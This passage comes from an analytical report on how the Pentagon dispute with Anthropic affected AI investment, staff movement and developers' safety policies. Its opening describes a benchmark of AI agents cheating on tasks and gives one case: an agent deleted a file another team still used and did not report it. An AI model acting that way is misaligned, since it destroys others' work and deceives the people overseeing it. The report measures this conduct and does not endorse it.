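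The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model faces 25 scenarios and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

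The table shows the last three editions of the institute's ratings alongside the cheating rates of four recent models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker, gives the rates for Claude and Grok.

| Developer | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Share of test runs in which a recent model cheated |
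|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | |
| Alibaba | | 0.98 | 0.87 | |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | |
| Mistral | | | 0.33 | |

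The experts who assign the ratings depend mostly on what companies publish, and the Future of Life Institute admits that this makes it hard to tell a secretive company from a careless one. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. xAI returned the previous surveys but not the latest one, which may explain some of its fall from 1.17 to 0.65. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, so the score partly reflects agreement with the institute's views.

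Scores can also change sharply for reasons that are hard to connect to a company's conduct. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled between the institute's summer edition in July 2025 and its December edition, then fell by more than half in the next. The three highest-rated developers had much steadier scores over the same three editions. Averaging the scores also gives the gap between a C and a B the same weight as the gap between an F and a D, which may be wrong if the worst developers cause most of the danger.

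For the Pentagon dispute, the index's largest fault is that it hardly measures usage restrictions. The institute added an indicator on military use in 2026, but it is one of nine indicators in one of the six areas. If the experts weighted all nine equally, moving a company from an F to an A on military use would raise its overall score by only about 0.07. The experts also don't treat Anthropic's position as a clear point in its favour, and they criticised its "questionable military engagements" despite its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The index mainly measures development commitments and openness, which the Pentagon was not objecting to.

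The cheating test has the advantage that a company can't improve its result by publishing a better policy. But it tests individual models, and those from one developer can differ widely. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, and Google's attitude to risk can't have differed that much between the two. A developer could also do well on the test by training honest agents, yet sell them for any purpose.

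### The effect on the industry's average caution

The ratings in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the December edition, are the best ones for this calculation because the experts gave them before the dispute became public. Keeping them fixed means that only the movement of money can change the average. Weighting each developer's rating by the billions it raised gives

before: (40 × 2.31 + 46.5 × 2.67 + 25 × 1.17)/111.5 = 2.20

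after: (122 × 2.31 + 182.6 × 2.67 + 85.7 × 1.17)/390.3 = 2.23

The difference is the selection term from the earlier formula, which adds up each developer's change in share multiplied by its rating. OpenAI's share fell by 4.6 percentage points, contributing −0.107. Anthropic's rose by 5.1 points (+0.136), and xAI's fell by 0.5 (−0.005). The total is +0.024, so new money moved very slightly towards the more highly rated developers.

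A result this close to zero depends on how the money is counted. The next table repeats the calculations for both the money and the cheating rates with other reasonable choices. The changes are calculated from unrounded figures.

| How the money is counted | Average safety rating | Change | Average cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the funding table | 2.20 to 2.23 | +0.02 | 13.4% to 13.3% |
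| OpenAI's $110 billion moved to the earlier period | 2.26 to 2.20 | −0.06 | 7.1% to 18.3% |
| Only a fifth of SpaceX's money counted | 2.20 to 2.45 | +0.25 | 13.4% to 5.3% |
| Both of these adjustments | 2.26 to 2.53 | +0.27 | 7.1% to 7.7% |
| xAI and SpaceX left out altogether | 2.50 to 2.53 | +0.02 | 2.6% to 2.8% |

Counting OpenAI's $110 billion on the day it was announced reverses the sign of the result. OpenAI then has only $12 billion in the later period, so SpaceX, which has a low rating, makes up a larger share of that period's total.

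Counting all of SpaceX's money is the most doubtful choice in the first two rows, because the later period then includes money for rockets and satellites, while the earlier one includes only xAI's. The one-fifth share comes from the two companies' merger, when they valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. SpaceX may well spend more than a fifth of the proceeds on AI. But with OpenAI's money in the earlier period, the average rating falls only if AI received more than about four fifths of what SpaceX raised.

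The row with both adjustments is probably the fairest, because it dates investments in OpenAI by when investors decided to make them and compares one AI business with another. In that row, the money moved towards developers the experts rate as more cautious, by about a quarter of a grade point, while average cheating hardly changed. The two measures differ because the experts rate Anthropic above OpenAI, but OpenAI's newest model cheats less than Anthropic's.

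In the unadjusted calculation, lowering Anthropic's rating alone from 2.67 to 2.21 would also erase the gain. Anthropic's score has barely moved over the last three editions, but experts who cared mostly about how agents behave might well rate it below OpenAI. The calculation also leaves out smaller developers, and an extra $5 billion in the later period for one rated as low as Mistral would cancel the gain. By contrast, leaving out the $35 billion that Amazon promised OpenAI conditionally barely changes the result.

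None of these rows measures selection pressure, the part of the change that retaliation caused. If the dispute diverted $20 billion from Anthropic to OpenAI after March, that would be 5.1% of the later total. The two companies' ratings differ by 0.36, so the diversion would have lowered average caution by about 0.02. If the same money went to SpaceX and all of it paid for AI, the average would have fallen by about 0.08. The swings in the table are large enough to hide effects of this size.

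The damage from moving capital thus depends heavily on which rival receives it. OpenAI is the closest substitute for Anthropic, and an investor who left Anthropic in March for political reasons could most easily have gone there. By the institute's ratings, that money would have moved to a slightly less cautious developer. The argument that retaliation sends money to reckless developers is stronger if the money goes to companies near the bottom of the ratings, but neither the timing nor the size of SpaceX's offering suggests that people bought its shares because of Anthropic's quarrel.

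### Whether investors' tastes can move a company's fortunes

Some investors may avoid Anthropic because they dislike its politics, regardless of the returns they expect. Economists have studied the same behaviour in people who refuse to own shares in tobacco or oil companies, and disagree about how much it costs those companies.

Hong and Kacperczyk (2009), in *The Price of Sin*, studied listed American companies in alcohol, tobacco and gambling. Pension funds and other institutions that worry about public criticism held less of these companies than of comparable ones, and fewer analysts followed them. Their shares earned roughly 3% a year more than similar shares. This evidence suggests that disapproval makes it more expensive for companies to raise money by selling shares, because investors require a higher return. But tobacco companies also faced huge lawsuits, and Hong and Kacperczyk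 accept that part of the extra return may have been compensation for that risk.

Berk and van Binsbergen's *The Impact of Impact Investing* argues that refusing to own a company's shares makes almost no difference to the company. When some investors sell, others buy, and the buyers need only a slightly better return to hold a little more than they otherwise would. The effect depends on the share of investors' wealth held by people who refuse, the shunned companies' share of the market, and how closely their stock prices move with the rest of the market. Using realistic values for these, Berk and van Binsbergen found the change in the cost of capital too small to affect what companies build.

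A standard model of investors who dislike risk shows why. Let q be the share of wealth that belongs to people who refuse to own a company, w the company's share of the market, σ the size of its typical yearly price swing, ρ the correlation between its shares and the rest of the market, and a the strength of investors' dislike of risk. The boycott raises the yearly return the company must offer by

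a × σ² × w × (1 − ρ²) × q/(1 − q)

The remaining investors have to own the whole company, so they hold more of it than they would like. They can offset some of the extra risk by owning less of other shares that move the same way, so the boycott has less effect when the company's shares are highly correlated with others.

A boycott hurts a company badly only when most investors join it. For a company that makes up 1.5% of the market, with σ = 50%, ρ = 0.5 and a = 2, the required return rises by 0.06 percentage points if investors with a tenth of all wealth refuse to own it. That lowers the company's value by about 1.2% if, as in the earlier example, it is growing at 7% and its required return was 12%. If investors with half of all wealth refuse, the required return rises by 0.56 points and the value falls by 10%.

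Listed companies have millions of potential buyers, but Anthropic was private until November. Only a limited number of funds and companies could buy its shares in February and May, and those shares made up much more than 1.5% of their holdings. If w is 15%, a boycott by a tenth of those investors raises the required return by over 0.6 percentage points and lowers Anthropic's value by 11%. Berk and van Binsbergen's reassuring result therefore applies much better to Anthropic after its listing than in March.

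The same arithmetic applies to investors who want to reward caution. People worried about AI safety who refuse to own SpaceX shares will hardly affect its cost of capital unless they control a large part of the market. Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that investors with a cause should keep their shares and use their votes. Investors in Anthropic mostly can't exert influence this way, because the founders and the trust control the important votes.

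This research is about investors who avoid a company for reasons unrelated to profit. When their boycott makes the company cheaper, other investors have a reason to buy. But if a government is likely to ban the company's products, expected profits are lower for every investor, so the lower price doesn't attract other buyers. Investors' political tastes are therefore a weak channel for retaliation, but the government's own threats can still do harm.

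Officials can also make indifferent investors reluctant to invest. The chip and cloud companies that bought Anthropic's shares in November supplied 22% of the new money it received. Since these companies need government contracts and licences, a quiet warning to a few of them might be more effective than a public campaign aimed at thousands of ordinary shareholders. Anthropic could probably have sold those shares to others, since the public offering was priced above its expected range. OpenAI would have found it harder to replace its investors, since 90% of its round came from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank.

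### Young laboratories with a safety purpose

Anthropic had tens of billions of dollars in revenue and reserves when it refused the Pentagon's terms. A safety-minded laboratory in its first years has neither, so Anthropic's good fortune may be weak evidence of how such a laboratory would fare.

Safe Superintelligence is the clearest example of such a laboratory. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in 2024 and said it would release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. In April 2025 it raised $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, with no product or revenue. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised about the same amount a few months later at a valuation of $12 billion. It had made no comparable promise to hold back its work.

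Both rounds came before the dispute, so they can't show how investors reacted to it. But a promise to sell nothing for years did not put investors off in 2025. They invested mostly because of the founders, and Sutskever had helped to make several of the discoveries behind modern AI, so the difference in valuation is not good evidence that investors rewarded caution. The Future of Life Institute rates neither company.

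A laboratory without customers is less exposed to a dispute like Anthropic's with the Pentagon, because it has no usage restrictions for officials to object to and no government contracts to lose. A development commitment, such as Safe Superintelligence's promise not to release early models, gives officials little reason to intervene, at least until the laboratory has something the military wants.

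It is more exposed in other ways. Anthropic could wait out a bad year, but a laboratory without revenue has to persuade investors again every year or two. If political trouble gives each of three funding rounds a 10% chance of failing, the laboratory has only a 73% chance of getting through all three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Its owners lose everything if any round fails, whereas a large developer that missed a round would just grow more slowly.

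A young company also depends on fewer people. One venture fund usually leads its funding round and sets the price, and others follow. If the lead investor withdraws, the round can end, whereas a single refusal changes nothing in a market with thousands of buyers. A start-up may also rent all its chips from one cloud company. If Hegseth had aimed his ban on doing business with Anthropic at a start-up instead, and its only supplier had held Pentagon contracts, the supplier could have dropped it at little cost. Anthropic's suppliers had invested billions of dollars in it and had a strong reason to wait for the courts.

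Researchers could test whether investors have become more wary by comparing new laboratories that publish restrictions on military use with similar ones that don't, before and after March 2026. The terms of the funding rounds would be more informative than their size. An investor worried about retaliation might still invest, but ask to get its money back first if the laboratory failed, or to have a board seat and a say in which customers the laboratory turned away. The laboratory could then raise as much money as before but have less freedom to keep its restrictions.

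## Where skilled staff go when a government punishes their employer

When an investor sells Anthropic shares because of the Pentagon dispute, another can buy them and the company carries on as before. A leading researcher is much harder to replace, because few people have trained a frontier model. Retaliation could therefore do more damage through staff than through investors, but only if it makes staff want to leave or stops them from doing their work.

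### Pay, approval and personal risk

People often accept lower pay for work they value. Scott Stern tested this in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) by comparing the job offers that different employers had made to the same biologists. Employers that let their scientists publish generally offered less money. Comparing offers made to different scientists hides this trade-off, because the best scientists tend to get offers that are better in every way.

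A company's refusal to let the military use its AI for certain purposes may appeal to researchers. If they admire the refusal that a government punished, the company can hire them for less than it would otherwise have to pay. But employees bear more of the risk than investors do, because an investor can own shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI, while an employee has to choose one.

The same punishment can attract one researcher to a company and drive away another with the same views. Suppose two developers each offer a researcher $1 million a year, half of it in shares, and the researcher would give up $100,000 to work for the one that refused the Pentagon. If retaliation makes that company's shares worth 5% less, the researcher loses $25,000 and still prefers to work there. Now suppose the researcher is not American and sees a 5% chance of losing the right to work there, which would cost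 them $3 million. That adds an expected loss of $150,000, so they would prefer the rival's offer.

The company's stand will also put some people off. Engineers who want to work on national defence have less reason to join a company that the Pentagon has excluded, and those already working on its defence projects may lose that work.

The experience of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, shows that researchers care about more than pay. In 2025 it began holding back some papers for six months so that competitors couldn't use them. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that researchers at Zeki Data, a British company that tracks careers, think the stricter rules may have weakened one of the laboratory's main attractions. But current and former staff told Nolan about cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and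 Anthropic before those companies went public.

### Movement that began before the dispute

Anthropic was winning the competition for staff well before its dispute with the Pentagon. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) found that 80% of the people Anthropic had hired over the previous two years were still there. The figure was 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI, according to Fortune (2025). Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and the ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to 1.

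Some of this imbalance may come from the companies' sizes, if the ratios compare numbers of people. If one company has 3,000 engineers and another has 1,000, and 5% of each group move to the other company, 150 people join the smaller company and 50 leave it, a ratio of three to one. A ratio of eight or eleven to one would require a real preference unless the difference in size was just as large.

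Zeki's figures for 2025 show a similar lead. Anthropic hired 22 researchers and advanced engineers for every one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. A fast-growing company will have a high ratio even if its staff are no more loyal than anyone else's. Since 2022, Anthropic's research and engineering staff had grown by about 152% a year and OpenAI's by 97%. If both companies grew at those rates in 2025, the ratios imply that Anthropic's departures equalled about 7% of its headcount at the start of the year, and OpenAI's about 21%. At OpenAI's departure rate, Anthropic would have hired about eight people for each one who left, so growth explains only part of the difference.

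The growth rates run to August 2026, but the other figures all predate the designation, so researchers' approval of Anthropic's refusal can't explain those figures. They are the baseline for judging what happened afterwards.

### Movement after February 2026

Zeki also tracked where people went when they left DeepMind in the 12 months to August 2026. Anthropic took 25% of them, Meta 21% and OpenAI 14%. About half of that period came after the designation, so the figures combine departures from before and after it. If departures were spread evenly and the dispute had halved Anthropic's share from about 33% to 17%, its share for the year would still be 25%. The figures therefore can't rule out a large loss, but they do show that Anthropic was the most popular destination over the full year.

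Well-known researchers kept joining Anthropic after the designation. In June a Nobel laureate left DeepMind for Anthropic, soon followed by two colleagues from AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure prediction system. Within a day of the laureate's departure, a co-leader of Google's Gemini models left for OpenAI. Nolan's account of why people were leaving DeepMind doesn't mention the Pentagon. These moves are weak evidence that researchers were rewarding Anthropic's stand, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the dispute made researchers avoid the company.

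Two senior people left OpenAI within about ten days of its Pentagon agreement and publicly explained why. One of them, Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics hardware, wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reports that she objected more to the process than to OpenAI's leaders, and that she planned to take some time off and then continue working on AI for physical machines. Some early reports overstated her role. In a statement printed in The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026), OpenAI said she was not a researcher and did not run the whole robotics division.

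The other was Max Schwarzer, OpenAI's vice president of research, who went to Anthropic. exchange4media's *OpenAI's VP of Research Max Schwarzer joins Anthropic* (2026) quotes a post in which he looked forward to returning to hands-on research and supporting friends at Anthropic "at this important time". That phrase may refer to the dispute. But Schwarzer also wrote that many trusted colleagues had moved there over the previous couple of years, which fits the older pattern. People also rarely arrange a move at that level in a few days.

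Both left OpenAI, the developer that had signed with the Pentagon, which is the opposite of what the fourth premise predicts. But two resignations are very few for a company of OpenAI's size, and only Kalinowski gave the agreement as the reason.

Much less is known about xAI, which has the lowest safety rating of the three developers that raised the most money. SignalFire (2026) includes xAI in its latest study of frontier laboratories, but the study covers the kinds of staff they employ, not how many moved between them. It found that recruiters and other human resources staff make up 9.2% of the laboratories' workforce, a larger share than at the big technology companies, and attributes this partly to poaching. Evidence that researchers had left Anthropic for xAI because of the dispute would strongly support the premise, since it would show skilled staff moving to a much less cautious developer.

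### Employees who objected and stayed

Far more employees protested than resigned. The Decoder reported that more than 100 Google AI staff wrote to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, asking the company to adopt Anthropic's two restrictions for Gemini. Google and OpenAI employees also published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. More than 450 people had signed it, almost 400 of them from Google, when Engadget published *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

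Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* that the number was close to 900 by 10 March. By then, more than 30 OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees, including Dean, had filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. They argued that punishing a leading American AI company would harm the country's industrial and scientific competitiveness. Dean left Google in August to start a company with three colleagues, but Nolan doesn't connect this with the dispute.

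Signing a letter is much easier than giving up a job and unvested shares, so the letters are better evidence of what employees believed than of what they would do. Still, they show that hundreds of people at the companies Anthropic recruits from supported its refusal.

Employee protests can change what an employer does without stopping the work they oppose. In 2018 Google employees objected to Project Maven, in which the company helped the US military analyse aerial surveillance images. Their objections contributed to Google's decision not to renew the contract, but Amazon and Microsoft took over the work, so the Pentagon still got the analysis it wanted.

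In 2026 OpenAI's leaders clearly felt some pressure too. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitting that the company "shouldn't have rushed" to announce its agreement. Altman also planned a meeting with all employees. But customers were angry as well, so it is unclear how much the staff's objections mattered.

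The industry may not benefit when cautious people move to Anthropic. If most of the employees who signed the letter left Google for Anthropic, Anthropic would gain skilled staff, but Google's managers would face less opposition the next time the Pentagon asked for something. In the fourth premise, the danger is that a safety-minded developer loses staff. The industry could also become less cautious when such a developer gains staff, if those people had been restraining its rivals.

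### Measures that act on staff directly

A government can deprive a company of its employees' work even if none of them leave. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026, it barred foreign nationals from using them, Fortune (2026) reported. The ban applied even inside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

The ban led Anthropic to switch the models off for its customers, and it also threatened the company's own research, because researchers who can't use a model can hardly test or improve it. If four in ten of a developer's researchers were not American, a rule like this would keep them from the developer's most important work even if none of them resigned.

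The restrictions covered only Anthropic's models, so while they lasted, they gave foreign researchers a reason to prefer a rival. They ended soon enough that few people are likely to have changed jobs over them, but a candidate choosing an employer for the next five years might still worry that the government would impose them again. If officials restricted every developer's best models in the same way, foreign researchers would have no such reason to leave Anthropic for another American company, though some might leave the country.

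Anthropic warned in its prospectus of unfavourable visa decisions. Many foreign employees in the United States hold visas tied to their employer, so a refusal can force them to move abroad. The warning does not show that officials have refused anyone. However, a government can delay or deny an application without announcing a policy, which would make retaliation hard to prove in court.

A company can partly offset visa refusals by employing people abroad. Anthropic already recruits heavily outside the United States. DeepMind's share of the research and engineering hires that Zeki counted across Europe, Africa and the Middle East fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26, and according to Nolan, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral gained the most. An overseas office would not have helped with the June restrictions, which depended on a person's nationality wherever they worked. A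 government could drive more staff away from a company with rules like these than with public insults, which may make the company more attractive to people who dislike the government.

### The law firms that sued and those that settled

The closest comparison is with the large American law firms that President Trump targeted in 2025. Axios' *As Big Law folds to Trump, some D.C. firms are fighting* (2025) reported that he chose firms that had employed or represented his critics. The orders suspended lawyers' security clearances, limited their access to federal buildings and told agencies to end contracts with the firms. Federal contractors had to disclose any dealings with a targeted firm so that agencies could review their contracts. This requirement threatened the firms' ordinary business in much the same way as Hegseth's attempt to stop military contractors from dealing with Anthropic.

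Jenner & Block, Perkins Coie, Susman Godfrey and WilmerHale sued, and four different district judges ruled that the orders violated the First Amendment. Nine other firms made agreements with the President. Paul Weiss was the first, in March 2025, and promised $40 million of free legal work. The other eight promised $900 million between them.

Paul Weiss had considered suing. In an email to staff, quoted in *WILL THE BIG COWERING LAW FIRMS NOW STAND UP TO TRUMP* (Michaels, 2026), its chairman wrote that the order "could easily have destroyed our firm". Some clients had already said they wanted to stay but could not. He doubted that winning in court would bring them back, because they might still see the firm as out of favor with the administration.

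Paul Weiss, Skadden, Willkie and Milbank also had reason to fear losing staff, because they all depended on star lawyers who handled corporate deals. The Yale law professor John Morley argued in Bloomberg Law's *Trump War on Big Law Exposes Wall Street Firms’ Soft Underbelly* (2025) that rivals would probably have hired those lawyers away during a long fight with the President. On this account, the risk of departures helped the government get what it wanted before many lawyers had left.

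But settling drove other lawyers out. Strom (2026), in *Paul Weiss Deal With Trump Haunts Industry One Year Later*, reports that 224 associates (the more junior lawyers) left Paul Weiss in the year after the agreement, up from 128 the year before. Total lawyer departures rose 70% to more than 260, while hiring fell by about a quarter. A group of litigators left to found their own firm. Damian Williams, a former federal prosecutor, moved to Jenner & Block, which he said "doesn't shy away from hard fights".

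These figures compare Paul Weiss only with its own past. Some of the increase could reflect a strong market for lawyers, and a separate scandal forced the chairman to step down in February 2026. Counting departures from Anthropic and OpenAI in the year before and the year after the designation would test the fourth premise much better than the resignations of a few well-known people.

The financial results don't clearly favour either response. The figures below come from *The 2026 Am Law 100 Is Out* (Above the Law, 2026) and *Jenner & Block Sees Another Double-Digit Growth Year in Revenue, Profit* (Adcox, 2026), and the average comes from *$12 Million Paydays, a $10 Billion Firm, and Biglaw's Best Run* (LawFuel, 2026). Equity partners are lawyers who own a share of the firm.

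| Firm | Response | Revenue growth in 2025 | Growth in profit per equity partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson Thacher | Settled | 22.7% | 11.8% |
| Kirkland & Ellis | Settled | 19.9% | 20.2% |
| Latham & Watkins | Settled | 18.6% | 21.3% |
| Skadden | Settled | 11.0% | |
| Paul Weiss | Settled | | 14.5% |
| Milbank | Settled | | 11.9% |
| Jenner & Block | Sued | nearly 15% | about 18% |
| The 100 highest-earning US firms | | 13.0% | 14.0% |

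Susman Godfrey, which sued, increased its revenue per lawyer by 20.4%, more than twice the average of 8.7%. The civil rights lawyer John Relman argues in Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Firms Who Surrendered to Trump’s Demands Ended up Losing* (2026) that the firms that settled lost partners and clients, while all four that sued increased their profits per partner. He may be right on both points, but most of the settling firms in the table also did well. Paul Weiss earned more per equity partner even though an unusual number of its associates left. One good year doesn't show the departures were harmless, since a damaged reputation may take longer to affect recruitment and the quality of a firm's work.

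Jenner's results also show why it is risky to credit growth to defiance. Like Anthropic's sales, Jenner's revenue was already growing quickly. It rose by more than 17% in 2024, before the order, and slightly more slowly in the year the firm sued. Its leaders told Adcox that the results did not reflect clients' reactions to the order or the lawsuit.

On 2 March 2026 the Justice Department told the D.C. Circuit that it would drop its appeals over the law firm orders, then reversed itself within 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump DOJ Fights to Revive Big Law Orders After Reversal*. Judge Neomi Rao, who voted to uphold Anthropic's exclusion, is one of the three judges hearing the case. Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* predicted a ruling within weeks of the hearing, but Michaels described the appeals as still pending on 5 November.

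Settling didn't end the administration's pressure on the other firms either. In July 2026 the Justice Department subpoenaed records about the agreements from all nine of them and from the four firms that had sued. The technology writer Mike Masnick quotes a *New York Times* report that some of the settling firms feared a new executive order if they resisted. According to Strom, the President had issued no orders against other firms since the judges ruled. A company that gives in to a government may therefore lose staff who disapprove and still face further demands.

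### How far the comparison applies to AI developers

Law firms and AI developers both depend on a small number of skilled people who could easily find work elsewhere. In both cases the government also tried to put pressure on the company through customers that held federal contracts, and judges blocked the broadest measures. The departures from Paul Weiss support some Anthropic investors' fear that giving in to the Pentagon would alienate employees.

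The firms that fought, however, tended to specialise in litigation, and clients paid them partly for their willingness to oppose the government. Jenner reported growing demand for its work on disputes with the government. Anthropic's refusal may have improved its reputation, but many of its customers buy Claude to write software, and the refusal didn't make it better at that.

Lawyers can also take clients with them. If a partner who brings in $50 million a year moves to a rival, much of that revenue may follow, and colleagues then have more reason to leave before the firm's income falls further. A punished law firm can collapse this way within months. A researcher who leaves Anthropic takes valuable knowledge to a rival, but Anthropic keeps the model and the customers who pay for it. The company could therefore defy the government for longer than a law firm could. Many of its employees also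 own shares, which gives them a financial reason to stay through a dispute they expect to pass.

The need for capital limits AI researchers in a way it doesn't limit lawyers. The litigators who left Paul Weiss needed little more than offices and clients to open their own firm. Law360's *Boutique Firms Emerge As Trump Admin's 'Achilles' Heel'* reports that small firms, which are less afraid of retribution than large ones, now handle an outsized share of cases against the administration.

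A few famous AI researchers can raise enough money to start their own companies. For example, a London company founded by a former DeepMind researcher raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. Most researchers can't do this, so they have to choose among the handful of developers that already own or rent enough chips. Because Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, researchers who objected to those terms could go there. If every large developer had accepted, these researchers could still have resigned, but they would have struggled to find an employer that had rejected the terms and could train a frontier model.

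## Whether developers changed their own safety commitments

By May 2026 Anthropic was the only AI developer that had refused the Pentagon's terms, according to Fortune (2026). Its rivals may have signed because they had seen what happened to Anthropic. In that case, retaliation made the industry less cautious by changing how rivals behaved, without any money or staff having to move. But the rivals may have wanted the contracts anyway, or have decided before the dispute that they could accept the terms. The dates and wording of the companies' documents help distinguish these explanations.

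### What Anthropic kept and what it gave up

Anthropic kept both of its contested usage restrictions through the ultimatum, the designation and its defeat in the appeals court. It had already given up most of its other restrictions on military use during ordinary bargaining with a customer in autumn 2025, months before Hegseth's threat.

Anthropic's development commitments, set out in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), changed much more. The RSP covers catastrophic risks such as AI-assisted biological weapons. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a version without that promise. Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum the same day, and Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*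 suggested that the two stories together painted "a chilling picture".

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the AI governance research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund compare Anthropic's old and new safety policies. The old policy committed Anthropic to strong future safeguards, which it could weaken if competitors did not match them. The new policy commits it to weaker safeguards, which it will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. For example, Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry protect models from theft by hostile states, but it no longer promises to do this alone. Anthropic did not lower any protections already in place, and it added regular public reports on its models' risks and a list of non-binding safety goals.

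Retaliation is an unlikely cause of this change. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he had been pushing for it for about a year. He thought the old policy distorted the company's judgement. Anthropic would have to stop development, perhaps for years, if it declared that a model had crossed certain thresholds, so staff felt enormous pressure to conclude that no model had. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave competition as a reason, saying that promises to act alone made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The CNN report that quotes him, *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* by Duffy and Eadicicco, also cites an unnamed source who said the change was unrelated to the Pentagon talks.

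These people all had reasons to deny that the company had given in to pressure. But the Pentagon had not asked Anthropic to drop its promise to pause, and dropping it did nothing to meet Hegseth's demand, which Amodei refused two days later.

Government policy played some part. Anthropic (2026) listed "an anti-regulatory political climate" among its reasons for the new version, along with the difficulty of proving that a model is dangerous and the cost of the strictest safeguards. The company had hoped that governments would eventually require every developer to take the same precautions. The federal government's failure to regulate the industry therefore helped weaken Anthropic's commitments, but this is different from punishing a company for having them.

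It is also unclear how much caution the industry lost. Anthropic's old policy had always contained an exception, at first only for extreme emergencies and later for cases where competitors went ahead without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. Others had understood the promise to pause as unconditional, and a critic commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic's employees had never described it as depending on what other companies did. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believed the company had broken its word. If Anthropic would never have paused anyway, its conduct changed less than its policy's wording, but competitors can still cite the new wording as a reason to weaken their own policies.

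The four revisions Anthropic made after the designation, all listed in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), are a better test of whether punishment frightened it. In April the company added that it might pause even where its policy did not require it to, and let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of its risk reports. In July it cut the number of employees entitled to see those reports in full, citing its growth and the sensitivity of the information. The four revisions matter far less than the February change, and the April ones slightly strengthened oversight.

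Under Anthropic's current policy, retaliation against one company could still affect others. Anthropic promises to delay development if it has a clear lead with a model that could greatly accelerate research in dangerous fields, or if every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The first condition would no longer be met if government measures cost Anthropic its lead, and the second would no longer be met if fear of the government led one competitor to abandon its safeguards. OpenAI has had a similar provision since April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. Neither company adopted these provisions because of retaliation, but retaliation could weaken the commitments of both.

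### The terms that other developers accepted

Developers also began loosening their rules on military use before the dispute. Google removed a pledge not to develop AI for weapons from its principles in February 2025, a year before the designation. Scientific American reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had also agreed to loosen their safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems. Hegseth's January 2026 order on "any lawful use" terms covered every AI supplier, so all of them would have faced that demand even if Anthropic had signed.

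The agreements for classified systems differ in detail. OpenAI published its main terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Google's terms are known mostly from a report by the news site The Information. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) and eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* summarise that report.

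| | Terms Anthropic insisted on | OpenAI, February and March 2026 | Google, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | Lawful uses, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes" | All lawful uses |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | The model may not direct them independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | The model "should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight |
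| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" | The model "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance |
| Safety filters | Anthropic trains the model but cannot alter a copy it has delivered | OpenAI keeps full control | Google adjusts them at the government's request |

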